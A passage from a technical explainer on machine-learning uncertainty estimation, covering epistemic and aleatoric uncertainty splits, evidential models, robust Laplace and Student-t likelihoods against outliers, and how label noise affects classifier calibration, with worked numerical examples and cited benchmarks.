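Disagreement worked about equally well for networks and tree models, with almost the same average epistemic scores. The aleatoric scores differ much more. The average for networks is 0.06, which means that foreign cases nearly always had *lower* aleatoric uncertainty than familiar ones. Treating unusually low aleatoric uncertainty as the warning sign for networks would have given an average score of 0.94, which is better than their epistemic score.

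A likely reason is that a ReLU network's confidence approaches 1 far from its training data. Each member's entropy then falls to almost zero, and the members can differ only in which class they predict. If they all predict the same class, the epistemic part also falls to almost zero. That could explain why the networks' epistemic part scored below 0.5 on five data sets, including New Thyroid.

To explain the results for boosted trees, Haas and Hüllermeier suggest that foreign cases tend to end up in leaves that hold a mixture of classes. The aleatoric part would then be high for these cases and could compete with the epistemic part. The scores support this for the seven data sets where the epistemic part was not the best, because the aleatoric part scored above 0.6 on each of them. On seven other data sets it scored below 0.5, and on one only 0.08, so foreign cases there must mostly have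 landed in leaves that were less mixed than those of familiar cases. The explanation therefore covers the exceptions but isn't a general rule about trees, because an outer leaf can be mixed or nearly pure, depending on the data set.

Individual scores may be unreliable because the researchers did not tune the models extensively and the results varied a lot between test splits. For example, the networks' epistemic score on one data set was 0.80 with a spread of 0.35.

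### Evidential models: a spread from one network

Evidential models are designed to provide the same information without an ensemble. An evidential network outputs a distribution over lists of class probabilities, rather than a single list as an ordinary classifier does. For two classes, this is a Beta distribution, again with a and b as counts of positive and negative cases. The forecast is a / (a + b), and a larger total a + b represents more evidence. With more classes, it is a Dirichlet distribution, which has one such count per class.

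The counts (1, 1) and (50, 50) both give a forecast of 0.5, which has an entropy of 1.00 bit. With (1, 1), every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, so 0.72 bits come from chance and 0.28 from uncertainty about the probability. With (50, 50), only probabilities near 0.5 are plausible, and the split is 0.99 and 0.01. A single network that learned the right counts could therefore distinguish an unknown probability from one known to be near 0.5 in one pass.

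In 2024 Jürgens and colleagues questioned whether evidential models represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully. The training loss gives reason to doubt it, because each training case has a class label but no target for how much evidence the network should report. A common approach is to average the loss over the network's whole predicted distribution. If two classes are equally frequent among identical training cases, the average log loss is 1.000 for the counts (1, 1), 0.746 for (5, 5) and 0.698 for (50, 50), and it keeps falling towards 0.693 as the counts grow. The loss therefore favours ever larger counts, whether there are ten training cases or ten million. Squared error has the same effect, because any spread in the distribution increases it. Developers can add a penalty that holds the counts down, but the reported uncertainty then depends partly on the strength of the penalty.

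If the loss depends only on the forecast a / (a + b), the problem is different. The pairs (1, 1) and (50, 50) both give a forecast of 0.5, so they get the same loss and the labels provide no basis for choosing between them.

Recent results support the critics. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, compared many uncertainty methods on ImageNet photographs, all based on the same 50-layer ResNet. One task was to withhold predictions in the most uncertain cases and keep accuracy high on the rest. A single ordinary network was highly competitive at this, and two evidential methods, EDL and PostNet, did consistently worse. Another task was to detect pictures from outside the training data, which showed textures, plants and animals. A deep ensemble clearly beat the single network at this, and the evidential methods were again among the worst. PostNet did poorly even though it is a density-based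 method, whose evidence should shrink for unfamiliar cases.

In the same benchmark, an ensemble added little when the aim was to find errors on familiar kinds of photograph, but much more when the photographs were of a different kind, so the extra computation may be worthwhile mainly when the data are unfamiliar.

### Is detecting unfamiliar inputs the right test?

Nobody knows the true epistemic uncertainty for a real photograph, so researchers often judge estimates of it by how well they detect unfamiliar inputs. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, tested this practice with wine data. They trained 17 methods to predict numerical values for white wines, then used each method's epistemic uncertainty to pick out red wines. Red wines as a group have very different chemical measurements from white wines, so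 in a second test the researchers chose red and white wines that were equally far from the training data. The table gives the AUROC for some of the methods and comparisons.

| Method | All wines | Equal distance |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| Gaussian process | 0.979 | 0.566 |
| SNGP-Het | 0.976 | 0.547 |
| Evidential network | 0.482 | 0.569 |
| Distance alone | 0.982 | 0.537 |
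| Classifier trained to tell red from white | 0.997 | 0.954 |

SNGP-Het is a distance-aware network with a Gaussian process as its last layer. On all wines, it did about as well as the deep ensemble, but distance alone did slightly better than both. A high score on such a test may therefore reflect little more than distance. This could also apply to the song data, whose values may lie far outside the range of a table about wine or thyroid disease.

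At equal distance, the deep ensemble was the best of the 17 methods because its members still disagreed more about red wines, but its score of 0.666 is weak. The trained classifier reached 0.954, so the measurements contained most of the information needed to tell the wines apart.

A more basic objection, which Wizgall and colleagues cite from Li and colleagues (2025), is that a classifier's uncertainty does not in general determine whether an input comes from outside the training distribution. The right class can be clear even when the input is unfamiliar, as when an X-ray from an unknown scanner shows an unmistakable tumour. A rare disease can also leave a model uncertain about a patient from the hospital that supplied the training data. Even a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty could fail the detection test in both cases.

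### Can the two parts be separated at all?

One side of the dispute doubts the split in principle. Wimmer and colleagues criticised the entropy measures in 2023, partly because they violate some theoretical requirements, according to papers by Haas and Hüllermeier and by Hofman and colleagues. With evidential counts of (1, 1), every probability is equally plausible, so nothing is known about how random the outcome is, yet the split attributes 0.72 of the 1.00 bits of total uncertainty to randomness. The aleatoric part is an average of the members' estimates, and if the members had little relevant training data, this average is itself uncertain.

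Another objection is that the two parts behave almost alike in some experiments. Mucsányi and colleagues (2024) treat a strong correlation between them as evidence that a method has failed to separate them. Haas and Hüllermeier found that it made little difference which part they used to reject likely errors, because the resulting curves were highly correlated.

However, a correlation does not prove failure, because the true quantities can be correlated too. For example, regions with noisy outcomes may also have few data. Checking this requires cases in which the truth is known, so Wizgall and colleagues kept the input columns of 13 real data sets and generated new target values from random processes they had specified themselves. For any training sample, they could then work out which functions remained plausible and how noisy the outcomes were.

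They define total uncertainty as the expected loss of the model's prediction over all the functions that remain plausible. For squared error it has three parts:

expected squared error = noise variance + variance of the plausible true values + (their mean − the model's prediction)²

Suppose the true average price of a kind of house is plausibly 300,000, give or take 20,000, and individual prices scatter around it by 30,000. The model predicts 280,000. In thousands, the expected squared error is 30² + 20² + 20² = 1,700. The first 900 is aleatoric and the other 800 is epistemic. If all members of an ensemble predict about 280,000, their disagreement is close to zero and includes almost none of the 800. Even a perfect estimate of the spread among plausible averages would leave out the last 400, which comes from the prediction being 20,000 below the center of that spread.

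The tests covered 312 combinations of data set, random process, type of noise and coverage of the input range, each with ten random seeds. Wizgall and colleagues compared each method's ranking of the inputs by uncertainty with the true ranking, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Across methods, the correlation ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty and from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty. SNGP-Het and another method based on Gaussian processes came closest to the true rankings for both types, while an evidential regression network was among the worst. Every method's epistemic estimate followed the spread of plausible values more closely than it followed the full epistemic uncertainty, as the house example would suggest.

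The true parts had an average correlation of 0.42 if epistemic uncertainty means only the spread of plausible values. A deep ensemble's two estimates had a correlation of 0.36, so by this definition they were not too strongly correlated. NGBoost-NIG, a boosted-tree method, had a correlation of 1.00, so its two estimates gave practically the same information about which inputs were uncertain. If epistemic uncertainty also includes the model's own error, the true correlation is lower, and even the deep ensemble's estimates are somewhat too strongly correlated.

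Some of the failures occur because a network computes nearly the same features for unrelated inputs. Spectral normalisation, which limits how strongly each layer can stretch its inputs, raised the correlation between estimated and true epistemic uncertainty by 0.10 to 0.11 for four methods that rely on a single network's features. It made no difference to ensembles or dropout, which estimate uncertainty from disagreement between predictions.

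These results support using the split to rank cases, for example to decide which ones need more training data. They give much less support to treating a value such as "0.35 bits epistemic" as a measurement. They cover only regression on generated targets, so they do not directly test the entropy split for classifiers. To test that, Paplhám and colleagues (2026) use data sets in which many people labelled each case, and estimate the true class probabilities from how often the annotators chose each label.

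## How do outliers in the training data distort uncertainty fitted by maximum likelihood?

A regression model, which predicts numbers such as house prices, can express uncertainty by outputting a spread along with each predicted value. Developers usually fit both by maximum likelihood under a Gaussian distribution (the normal bell curve), which makes the fit very sensitive to outliers. If a few house prices in the training data were typed with an extra zero, the model may predict too high a price and far too large a spread for similar houses.

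### A network that predicts a mean and a spread

Nix and Weigend showed in 1994 that a neural network can learn both values. For each input, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, with an exponential or similar function to keep σ positive. The loss for a training case with target y is its negative log-likelihood, here without a constant:

log σ + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

A larger σ reduces the weight of the squared error, and the log σ term keeps the network from predicting a huge σ everywhere. If σ is fixed, only the squared error affects the fit, so ordinary squared-error training is maximum likelihood with a constant σ.

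The derivatives of the Gaussian log-likelihood show how strongly one case pulls on the predicted mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the error is r = y − μ, the pull on μ is r/σ² and the pull on log σ is r²/σ² − 1. When σ is 1, a target 10 above μ pulls μ up with a strength of 10 and log σ up with a strength of 99. A target close to μ pulls log σ down with a strength of at most 1, so it takes about a hundred such targets to balance one outlier.

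Suppose that 90% of the targets at some input follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a faulty sensor puts the other 10% at +10. The Gaussian fit has the mean and variance of all the targets together:

mean = 0.1 × 10 = 1.0

variance = 0.9 × (1 + 1²) + 0.1 × 9² = 9.9

The variance is 9.9, of which the outliers contribute 8.1. The standard deviation is therefore 3.15, about three times that of the good cases. The model's 90% interval runs from −4.2 to 6.2 and contains almost every good case, so the model is badly underconfident about them.

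A network can learn a different μ and σ for each input. If a sensor fails only at night, a flexible network can raise σ for night-time inputs alone. But when the training data contain few cases of each kind of input, an outlier also changes the network's predictions for similar inputs.

### The Laplace likelihood

Nair, Hochgeschwender and Olivares-Mendez (2022), in *Maximum Likelihood Uncertainty Estimation*, propose replacing the Gaussian with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavier tails. Its density is exp(−|y − m|/s) / (2s), where m is the centre and s the scale, so the loss is

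log(2s) + |y − m| / s.

Each target contributes a log-likelihood gradient of magnitude 1/s to the centre, however far away it is. These gradients cancel when equally many targets lie above and below the centre, so the fitted centre is the median. The gradient for log s is |r|/s − 1, where r is the target's error. These gradients sum to zero when s equals the average absolute error, so that is the fitted s.

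In the example, the median is 0.14, the point below which 0.5/0.9 = 55.6% of the good cases lie. The average distance from it is 0.81 for the good cases and 9.86 for the outliers, so s = 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 9.86 = 1.71. The standard deviation of a Laplace distribution is √2 × s, which gives 2.42, compared with 1.13 without the outliers. The Laplace likelihood therefore limits the effect of outliers on the centre far more than on the spread.

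Nair and colleagues also state that the loss never falls as s rises, which is incorrect. Its derivative with respect to s is (s − |r|)/s², which is negative when s is smaller than the absolute error |r| and positive when s is larger, so the loss is lowest at s = |r|. For an error of 2, the loss is 2.69 at s = 1, 2.39 at s = 2 and 2.58 at s = 4. If the loss always rose with s, training would shrink every predicted spread towards zero. The mistake doesn't affect their experiments, which use the correct loss.

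### Why a Student-t likelihood also protects the spread

The Student-t distribution has a centre m, a scale τ and a number of degrees of freedom ν, which sets how heavy the tails are. A small ν means heavy tails, and for very large ν the distribution becomes Gaussian. Without constants, the loss is

log τ + ((ν + 1)/2) × log(1 + r²/(ντ²)).

The Student-t negative log-likelihood grows quadratically for small errors but only logarithmically for large ones, as *Robust Heteroskedastic Matrix Factorization* (2026) points out. For a target at distance r from the centre, with scale τ and ν degrees of freedom, the pull on the centre is (ν + 1)r / (ντ² + r²), which shrinks towards zero as r becomes very large. The pull on log τ is (ν + 1)r² / (ντ² + r²) − 1, which is always below ν. The table compares the pulls when the scale is 1.

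| Likelihood | Pull on the centre, error 10 | Pull on the centre, error 100 | Pull on the log spread, error 10 | Pull on the log spread, error 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 10 | 100 | 99 | 9,999 |
| Laplace | 1 | 1 | 9 | 99 |
| Student-t, ν = 3 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 2.88 | 3.00 |

The next table gives the fits for the example. The last three columns show the width of the 90% interval without outliers, with 10% of the targets at +10, and with 10% of the targets at +100. The correct width for the good cases is 3.3.

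| Likelihood | Centre, outliers at +10 | Standard deviation, outliers at +10 | Width, no outliers | Width, outliers at +10 | Width, outliers at +100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.00 | 3.15 | 3.3 | 10.4 | 98.7 |
| Laplace | 0.14 | 2.42 | 3.7 | 7.9 | 49.3 |
| Student-t, ν = 3 | 0.06 | 1.88 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 5.2 |

Moving the outliers from +10 to +100 hardly changes the Student-t interval. This protection fails if the share of distant targets exceeds 1/(ν + 1), which is 25% for ν = 3 and 17% for ν = 5. A distant target pulls log τ up with a strength of almost ν, while a central one pulls it down with a strength of at most 1, so above that share the scale τ grows until the distant targets are no longer distant.

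### The 2022 outlier benchmark

Nair and colleagues compared their Laplace network with a Gaussian network, a deep ensemble and evidential regression. They measured the error of the predictions and the interval score, which judges a prediction interval from l to u:

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance of y from the interval, if y lies outside)

A lower score is better. For a 95% interval, α is 0.05, so each unit by which the target misses the interval adds 40 to the score. If the interval runs from 10 to 20 and the target is 21, the score is 10 + 40 = 50. An interval from 8 to 22 would have scored 14. (The paper gives α as 95%, presumably meaning the coverage. With α = 0.95 in the formula, a miss would add only about 2 per unit.) Log loss is comparable across distributions if the formulas keep their constants, but Nair and colleagues chose this score because they consider log loss not comparable.

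Amini and colleagues proposed evidential regression in 2020 as the counterpart of evidential classification for numerical targets. A single network outputs four numbers, m, v, a and b, that describe a distribution over the plausible means and variances of a Gaussian. The prediction is m, the aleatoric variance is b/(a − 1) and the epistemic variance is b/(v(a − 1)). Averaging over the plausible Gaussians gives a Student-t distribution with 2a degrees of freedom and a squared scale of b(1 + v)/(va).

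The likelihood of the data doesn't determine how the variance divides into aleatoric and epistemic parts. With a = 3, setting b = 4 and v = 1 gives an aleatoric variance of 2 and an epistemic variance of 2, while setting b = 6.4 and v = 4 gives 3.2 and 0.8. Both settings produce the same Student-t distribution, so they give every target value the same likelihood.

The researchers trained networks with four layers of 100 units on a sine wave whose noise grows from left to right. They added outliers in steps, up to 50% of the data, and looked for the breakdown point, the share of outliers beyond which the estimates go badly wrong. The predictions of the Gaussian network and the ensemble broke down at 10%. An ensemble is unlikely to help much, because all its members learn from the same outliers. The uncertainty estimates of evidential regression also broke down at 10%. Evidential regression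 fits a Student-t distribution, but the tails are heavy only if the network learns a small value for the parameter a. The Laplace network did best on both predictions and uncertainty.

The Laplace network was also tested on nine standard regression data sets, with 20 random splits each. Its prediction error was statistically comparable to the other methods' on eight of them, and its interval score on all nine. The description of this experiment mentions no added outliers, so the main result is that the Laplace loss does little harm to performance on ordinary data.

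The largest test, on depth estimation, used NYU-Depth-v2, a collection of indoor photographs with the distance to the camera for every pixel. The researchers simulated depth-sensor errors in about 27,000 training images and tested on correct depths. Training on outliers made all three methods worse. Prediction error rose most for evidential regression, and interval score worsened most for the Gaussian network. The Laplace network changed least and had the best calibration overall. Evidential regression was well calibrated on average, but its results varied widely over the three training runs.

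The researchers also tested these networks on outdoor street scenes from the ApolloScape collection, which were unlike anything in training. Only the Laplace network's uncertainty clearly separated these scenes from the indoor images, and evidential regression separated them least. When the researchers slightly altered indoor images to provoke wrong predictions, uncertainty rose for the Laplace and Gaussian networks and rose least for the evidential one.

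The benchmark supports using a heavier-tailed distribution than the Gaussian, but it doesn't show that Laplace is the best choice. It didn't test other heavy-tailed distributions, such as the Student-t, which limits the effect of outliers on the fitted spread as well.

### Heavier tails in work from 2025 and 2026

Pourkamali-Anaraki (2025), in *Probabilistic Neural Networks (PNNs) with t-Distributed Outputs*, trained networks that output all three Student-t parameters, so ν can differ from input to input. In one test, the targets followed a straight line with noise that increased with x, and 10% of the 1,000 training cases received extra noise three times as strong. The nominal 90% intervals had 95% coverage for both the Student-t and the Gaussian network, but their average width was 5.20 for Student-t and 6.36 for Gaussian.

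The difference was much larger on a data set of 10,000 student performance records, but there the Gaussian network was probably also poorly trained. Its intervals were 198 wide on average with one layer of eight units, though all the scores lie between 10 and 100. With three layers of 32 units, the average width fell to 9.0, close to the Student-t network's 7.0. The data were the same, so outliers alone can't explain the width of 198.

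Pourkamali-Anaraki also tested quantile regression, which learns the two ends of the interval directly. To learn the 95% quantile q, the network minimises 0.95 × (y − q) for targets above q and 0.05 × (q − y) for targets below. A target's influence on q doesn't grow with its distance from q. In the test with extra noise, this method produced narrower intervals than the Student-t network and still covered the intended 90%. However, it would fail in the example with 10% of the targets at +10, because the 95% quantile would then be +10. It resists outliers only if fewer than 5% of the targets are outliers on that side.

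Hsia, Heyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Likelihood distributions*, asked whether the likelihood should match the true noise. They trained Bayesian networks, which have a distribution over each weight, on artificial data with known noise and on two real data sets. They scored the predictions with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the squared gap between the predicted cumulative probability and a step from 0 to 1 at the observed value. A Student-t likelihood with ν = 5 often did best, even when the noise had a different shape. It had the best CRPS for all nine network sizes on power-plant data and for eight of the nine on German electricity demand.

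The Gaussian likelihood usually had the better CRPS when there were only 300 cases and the noise was Gaussian. In a larger experiment with 20 input features, it also did better in half of the settings with strong Gaussian noise. Calibration on the real data hardly depended on the likelihood.

Hsia and colleagues also found that ν = 2 gave a CRPS of 4.54, against 0.14 for ν = 5. They set the scale to the predicted standard deviation times √((ν − 2)/ν), plus 0.00001, so at ν = 2 the scale is 0.00001 whatever the network predicts. The result therefore doesn't show that very heavy tails are harmful.

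Another approach keeps the Gaussian but gives less weight to cases that are improbable under the current model. Ghosh and Jana (2026), in *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences*, train networks this way and prove that their algorithm converges under mild conditions. The method multiplies each case's influence by a power of its predicted density. With an exponent of 0.1, a target 10 standard deviations from the predicted mean gets exp(−5), or about 0.7%, of the weight of a target at the mean. With an exponent of zero, all weights are equal and the method is ordinary maximum likelihood.

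### Hard cases that Gaussian training neglects

Training with a Gaussian likelihood can also fail when there are no outliers. In *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) trained a network on a sine wave with almost no noise. The network reached the best possible fit after 100,000 updates with squared error, but its fit was still poor after 10 million updates with the Gaussian likelihood.

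The cause is the division by σ² in the pull on the mean, r/σ², where r is the error. Early in training, the network predicts a σ that matches its current errors, so the pull is about 1/|r|. A case with an error of 0.01 then has a pull of 100, while a case with an error of 0.3 has a pull of only 3.3. Training therefore keeps improving predictions that are already good and does little to improve the rest of the curve, which the network treats as noise.

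This fault is consistent with the strong influence of outliers because the two occur in different circumstances. An outlier among well-predicted cases has a strong influence on the fit because σ is small there. Where the network predicts every case badly, σ is large, so even big errors have a weak influence.

Seitzer and colleagues propose multiplying each case's loss by σ^(2β), treated as a constant when calculating the derivatives. Each case then pulls on the predicted mean with strength r/σ^(2−2β), where r is its error. If two cases have the same error but σ is 0.1 for one and 1 for the other, the first pulls 100 times as hard with β = 0 (ordinary Gaussian training), 10 times as hard with β = 0.5, and equally hard with β = 1, as in squared-error training.

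The researchers found that β = 0.5 was generally the best compromise. On the task of predicting how a robot's action moves an object, it reduced the error from 0.0192 to 0.0064 in a simple simulation and from 0.00163 to 0.00096 in a complex one. They also compared the losses on 12 standard data sets. The table shows on how many of these each loss was statistically indistinguishable from the best.

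| Loss | Prediction error | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 12 | no spread predicted |
| Gaussian | 5 | 3 |
| Weighted Gaussian, β = 0.5 | 7 | 5 |
| Student-t | 5 | 10 |

The Student-t likelihood gave better distributions but no better predictions than the plain Gaussian. The weighted loss corrects the neglect of hard cases, but it also restores the influence of outliers wherever σ is large. In the simple robot simulation, Gaussian training had neglected the most important cases, which were the ones containing the physical interactions. If those cases had been sensor errors, neglecting them would have been right. The loss can't distinguish important cases from errors, so the developers have to decide which they are.

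### Boosted trees that predict a distribution

Duan, Avati and colleagues (2019), in *NGBoost*, extended boosted trees to predict whole distributions instead of single values. The user chooses a distribution and a scoring rule. In every round, the algorithm adds one tree for each parameter of the distribution, so a Gaussian needs one tree for μ and one for log σ.

With ordinary gradients, cases close to the initial mean dominate training, much as in the networks that Seitzer and colleagues studied. NGBoost avoids this by using the natural gradient, which rescales each step according to how much it changes the predicted distribution. For a Gaussian, NGBoost then fits the tree for μ to the plain error r and the tree for log σ to (r²/σ² − 1)/2. On a yacht data set, this reduced the log loss from 3.29 to 0.20.

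The natural gradient doesn't protect against outliers. With σ = 1, a target 10 away from the predicted mean still contributes 10 to the tree for μ and 49.5 to the tree for log σ. Duan and colleagues used the Gaussian and maximum likelihood in all their experiments, and according to *Probabilistic Stellar Age Estimation for Gaia XP Stars with NGBoost* (2026), the Gaussian is still a common choice.

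NGBoost can also minimise CRPS, which Duan and colleagues describe as a generally accepted robust alternative to maximum likelihood. For a Gaussian forecast, the gradient from a single target is then at most 1 in size for μ and 0.56 for σ, however distant the target is. In the example with 10% of the targets at +10, minimising CRPS gives a mean of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 1.30, against 1.0 and 3.15 for maximum likelihood. Moving the outliers to +100 changes neither CRPS value noticeably. A user can therefore gain much of the robustness while keeping a Gaussian forecast. *Leveraging Continuous Trade Data for Intraday Imbalance Price Forecasting* (2026) trains NGBoost with CRPS to predict electricity prices.

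Other boosting methods offer different distributions. *From Point to probabilistic gradient boosting for claim frequency and severity prediction* (2024) reviews several of these methods for insurance claims. XGBoostLSS and cyc-GBM, like NGBoost, grow a separate sequence of trees for each parameter of the chosen distribution. PGBM estimates only a mean and a variance, which rules out distributions such as the gamma, whose values are always positive.

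Boosting can be sensitive to outliers even with a robust loss. *Robust XGBoosting for Regression* (2026), which deals with single-value predictions, found that standard XGBoost was not robust to outliers even with its built-in Pseudo-Huber loss, which grows only linearly for large errors. This may be because XGBoost calculates a leaf's value by dividing the sum of the loss's first derivatives by the sum of its second derivatives. For this loss, the second derivatives are almost zero when targets are far from the prediction, so a leaf with mostly outliers can get a very large value. The paper proposes versions of XGBoost that are substantially more robust. In its exploratory tests, LightGBM was more vulnerable to outliers than XGBoost, even with robust losses.

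### When the extreme values are real

Suppose the targets in the example are insurance losses relative to a typical year, and the 10% at +10 are genuine disasters. The average loss is then 1.0, which is the Gaussian fit's estimate. Premiums based on the Laplace centre of 0.14 or the Student-t centre of 0.06 would be far too low to pay the claims.

None of the three distributions describes the disasters well. The actual probability of a loss above 9 is 10%, but it is only 0.55% under the Gaussian fit, 0.28% under the Laplace fit and 0.19% under the Student-t fit. Heavy tails suit occasional extreme values that become rarer further from the centre, but the disasters form a separate group, which needs a distribution with two peaks or a model of its own.

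Hsia and colleagues found a milder version of this conflict with lognormal noise, which has a long tail on one side. The Gaussian likelihood often gave lower squared error, although the Student-t likelihood usually gave better CRPS.

*Mask2Cause* (2026) shows how much robustness can worsen a method's results. The paper presents a method for finding which variables in a time series influence which others, and some of the influences it studies affect only the variance of another variable. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of reported influences that are real with the share of real influences that the method finds.

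| Noise in the data | Gaussian likelihood | Student-t likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy-tailed | 0.495 | 0.815 |
| Gaussian | 0.970 | 0.539 |

The Student-t likelihood probably did poorly on Gaussian noise because it limits the influence of large errors, which carry much of the information about variance. The paper recommends this heavier-tailed likelihood only when the data contain many extreme values.

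Some losses for boosted trees go further and almost entirely remove the influence of targets far from the prediction. *Stop Suppressing the Tail* (2026), a paper on cause and effect in extreme events, includes one that multiplies each error r by a weight of exp(−γr²/(2σ²)), where σ is the standard deviation. With γ = 0.5, a target three standard deviations from the prediction has a weight of 0.11, and one ten standard deviations away has a weight of practically zero. This is suitable when the outliers are typing errors in house prices, but a model of flood damage trained with this loss would learn almost nothing from the worst floods.

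Held-out data can't show whether extreme values are errors. If the test targets contain the same sensor faults as the training targets, a model whose predicted distribution allows for those faults gets a better log loss. Nair and colleagues avoided this in their depth test by using correct depths as targets, whereas Pourkamali-Anaraki generated test cases by the same process as the training cases, including the outliers. Developers working with a faulty sensor need test targets that someone has checked, while those modelling insurance losses should keep disasters in the test data.

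## What do wrong labels do to a classifier's probabilities?

A classifier becomes underconfident if it learns how often the labels are wrong, and overconfident if it memorises the individual wrong labels. This happens even though a wrong label can only be another class, whereas a mistyped house price can be off by any amount.

### Learning the noisy frequencies

Suppose annotators make a mistake with probability ω and then pick one of the other K − 1 classes at random. If a class has a true probability of p, its label can appear because the class is right and the annotator records it correctly, or because another class is right and the annotator picks this one by mistake. Together, the label's frequency is

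p̃ = (1 − ω)p + (1 − p) × ω/(K − 1).

With ten classes, ω = 0.2 and p = 0.99, this gives 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.022 = 0.79. Maximum likelihood fits the frequencies in the training labels, so a model that fits them perfectly gives 79% confidence to predictions that are right 99% of the time.

Olmin and Lindsten (2022), in *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels*, prove that errors of this kind do not change the most probable class as long as ω is below (K − 1)/K, even if ω varies between inputs. They also prove that the resulting probabilities are not calibrated. On a simple two-class data set, flipping 20% of the training labels lowered a small network's accuracy only from 99.2% to 98.4%, but its predictions became clearly less certain.

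One-sided label errors can also change the predicted class. If a hospital files 40% of its diseased X-rays under "no finding" and makes no mistakes in the other direction, a true disease probability of 0.7 becomes 0.42 in the labels, which is below the usual 0.5 threshold for predicting disease.

### When does a network become overconfident instead?

A model that memorises its training set can be overconfident when some of the labels are wrong. For example, it might give each new case the label of the most similar training case, with a probability close to 1. If 20% of the training labels are wrong and the classes are otherwise clearly distinct, the model is right about 80% of the time but almost 100% confident.

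A network can go from underconfident to overconfident during training, because it usually learns the general pattern before it memorises the exceptions. *ProSelfLC* (2022) reports that confidence was far below accuracy before networks began to fit the wrong labels, and that the gap was larger with 40% wrong labels than with 20%.

In *On the Role of Dataset Quality and Heterogeneity in Model Confidence*, Zhao, Chen and Oymak (2020) trained a network on CIFAR-100 after giving each label a 30% chance of being corrupted. The network was underconfident on test images, whereas the same network trained on clean labels was overconfident. They attribute the underconfidence to when training ended. Validation accuracy peaked after 61 passes through the noisy data, compared with 172 for clean data, and the network had not yet fitted all the labels. They argue that a large network trained until it fits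 every label will end up with confidence near 100%.

Networks can reach that stage. Olmin and Lindsten trained a network on handwritten digits with up to 50% of the labels wrong. With cross-entropy, it fitted almost all the training labels within 500 passes through the data, while its accuracy on clean test images fell. They didn't track calibration, but fitting a label under cross-entropy means giving it a high probability, so the network probably became overconfident.

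Underconfidence also occurs in recent language-based classifiers. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, fine-tuned a model that reads a message and chooses among named answers, such as the department that should handle a support ticket. They replaced some of the training labels at random and tested the model on unaltered labels. The numbers are in percentage points.

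| Wrong training labels | Change in accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | +6.6 |
| 10% | −0.2 | −4.6 |
| 20% | −3.4 | −12.3 |
| 40% | −8.7 | −24.3 |

With 10% wrong labels, accuracy hardly changed, but the model went from overconfident to underconfident. With 40% wrong labels, its confidence averaged about 54% and its accuracy was about 78%. Its predictions would match roughly half of a set of labels with the same share of errors, which is near its average confidence, so the model was close to calibrated for the noisy labels.

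Each noisy result comes from a single training run with only four passes through the data, which leaves little time for memorising. The training program also fitted temperatures on labels with the same share of errors, which may explain part of the underconfidence.

The type of label error also matters. When Khan and Misri replaced 20% of the labels with the wrong answer the model most easily confuses with the right one, accuracy fell by 7.4 points, compared with 3.4 points for random errors. Errors that consistently favor the same wrong answer look like a real pattern to the model, whereas random errors largely cancel out.

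### Losses that limit the influence of a wrong label

If a model gives a probability of 0.001 to the class on the label, the log loss is 6.9, whereas the multiclass Brier score never exceeds 2. The derivatives used in training differ even more. With two classes and a probability p for the recorded label, the derivative with respect to the margin has magnitude 1 − p for log loss and 4p(1 − p)² for the Brier score. At p = 0.001, these are 0.999 and 0.004, so a label that contradicts a confident prediction has almost no effect on training with the Brier score.

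This can delay memorising, but it doesn't change the ideal prediction. Both losses are strictly proper, so with unlimited data both are lowest when the predicted probability matches the label's frequency in the noisy data, which is 0.79 in the ten-class example.

Some losses have a minimum that random label errors do not move. A loss is symmetric if its values for all K possible labels add up to a constant C, whatever the prediction. Let L be the loss for the true label. With random errors at rate ω, the expected loss is

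(1 − ω)L + (C − L) × ω/(K − 1) = [1 − ωK/(K − 1)] × L + a constant.

As long as the factor in square brackets is positive, the predictions that minimise the loss on clean labels also minimise it on noisy ones. Mean absolute error, which for a classifier is proportional to 1 − p, has this property. But with two classes, the forecast that minimises its expected value is always 0 or 1. Olmin and Lindsten prove that no symmetric loss can guarantee calibration, even with unlimited clean data.

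Generalised cross-entropy, which Zhang and Sabuncu proposed in 2018, is a compromise between log loss and absolute error:

loss = (1 − p^q) / q

Generalized cross-entropy is (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability the model gives to the labelled class. It approaches log loss as q approaches 0, and equals 1 − p at q = 1. A common choice is q = 0.7, which limits the loss to 1.43. The gradient with respect to the margin has size p^q(1 − p), which is 0.008 at p = 0.001 when q = 0.7.

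Generalised cross-entropy isn't a proper scoring rule. With two classes, its best forecast raises the odds to the power 1/(1 − q), which is 3.3 for q = 0.7. The table gives the best forecasts when 20% of the labels in a two-class problem are flipped.

| True probability | Log loss or Brier score | Generalised cross-entropy, q = 0.7 | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 1 |
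| 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 1 |

Generalised cross-entropy exaggerates the classifier's confidence. At a true probability of 0.99, this happens to cancel the effect of the wrong labels, but at 0.70 it makes the forecast too high. With clean labels, the forecast at 0.70 would be 0.94. Generalised cross-entropy therefore still needs post-hoc calibration.

Robust losses do not reliably prevent memorising either. In the digit experiment, a network trained with absolute error from random weights kept a high accuracy on clean test images. Olmin and Lindsten then started from a network that had already memorised the wrong labels under cross-entropy. Training it with absolute error did not undo the memorising, and the training loss was lower than from the random start. The first network seemed robust because its training got stuck before it reached the lowest loss. This fits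 the derivative, p(1 − p), which is close to zero both when the network gives a wrong label a probability near 0 and when it has memorised the label and gives it a probability near 1.

### Mislabelled cases in trees and forests

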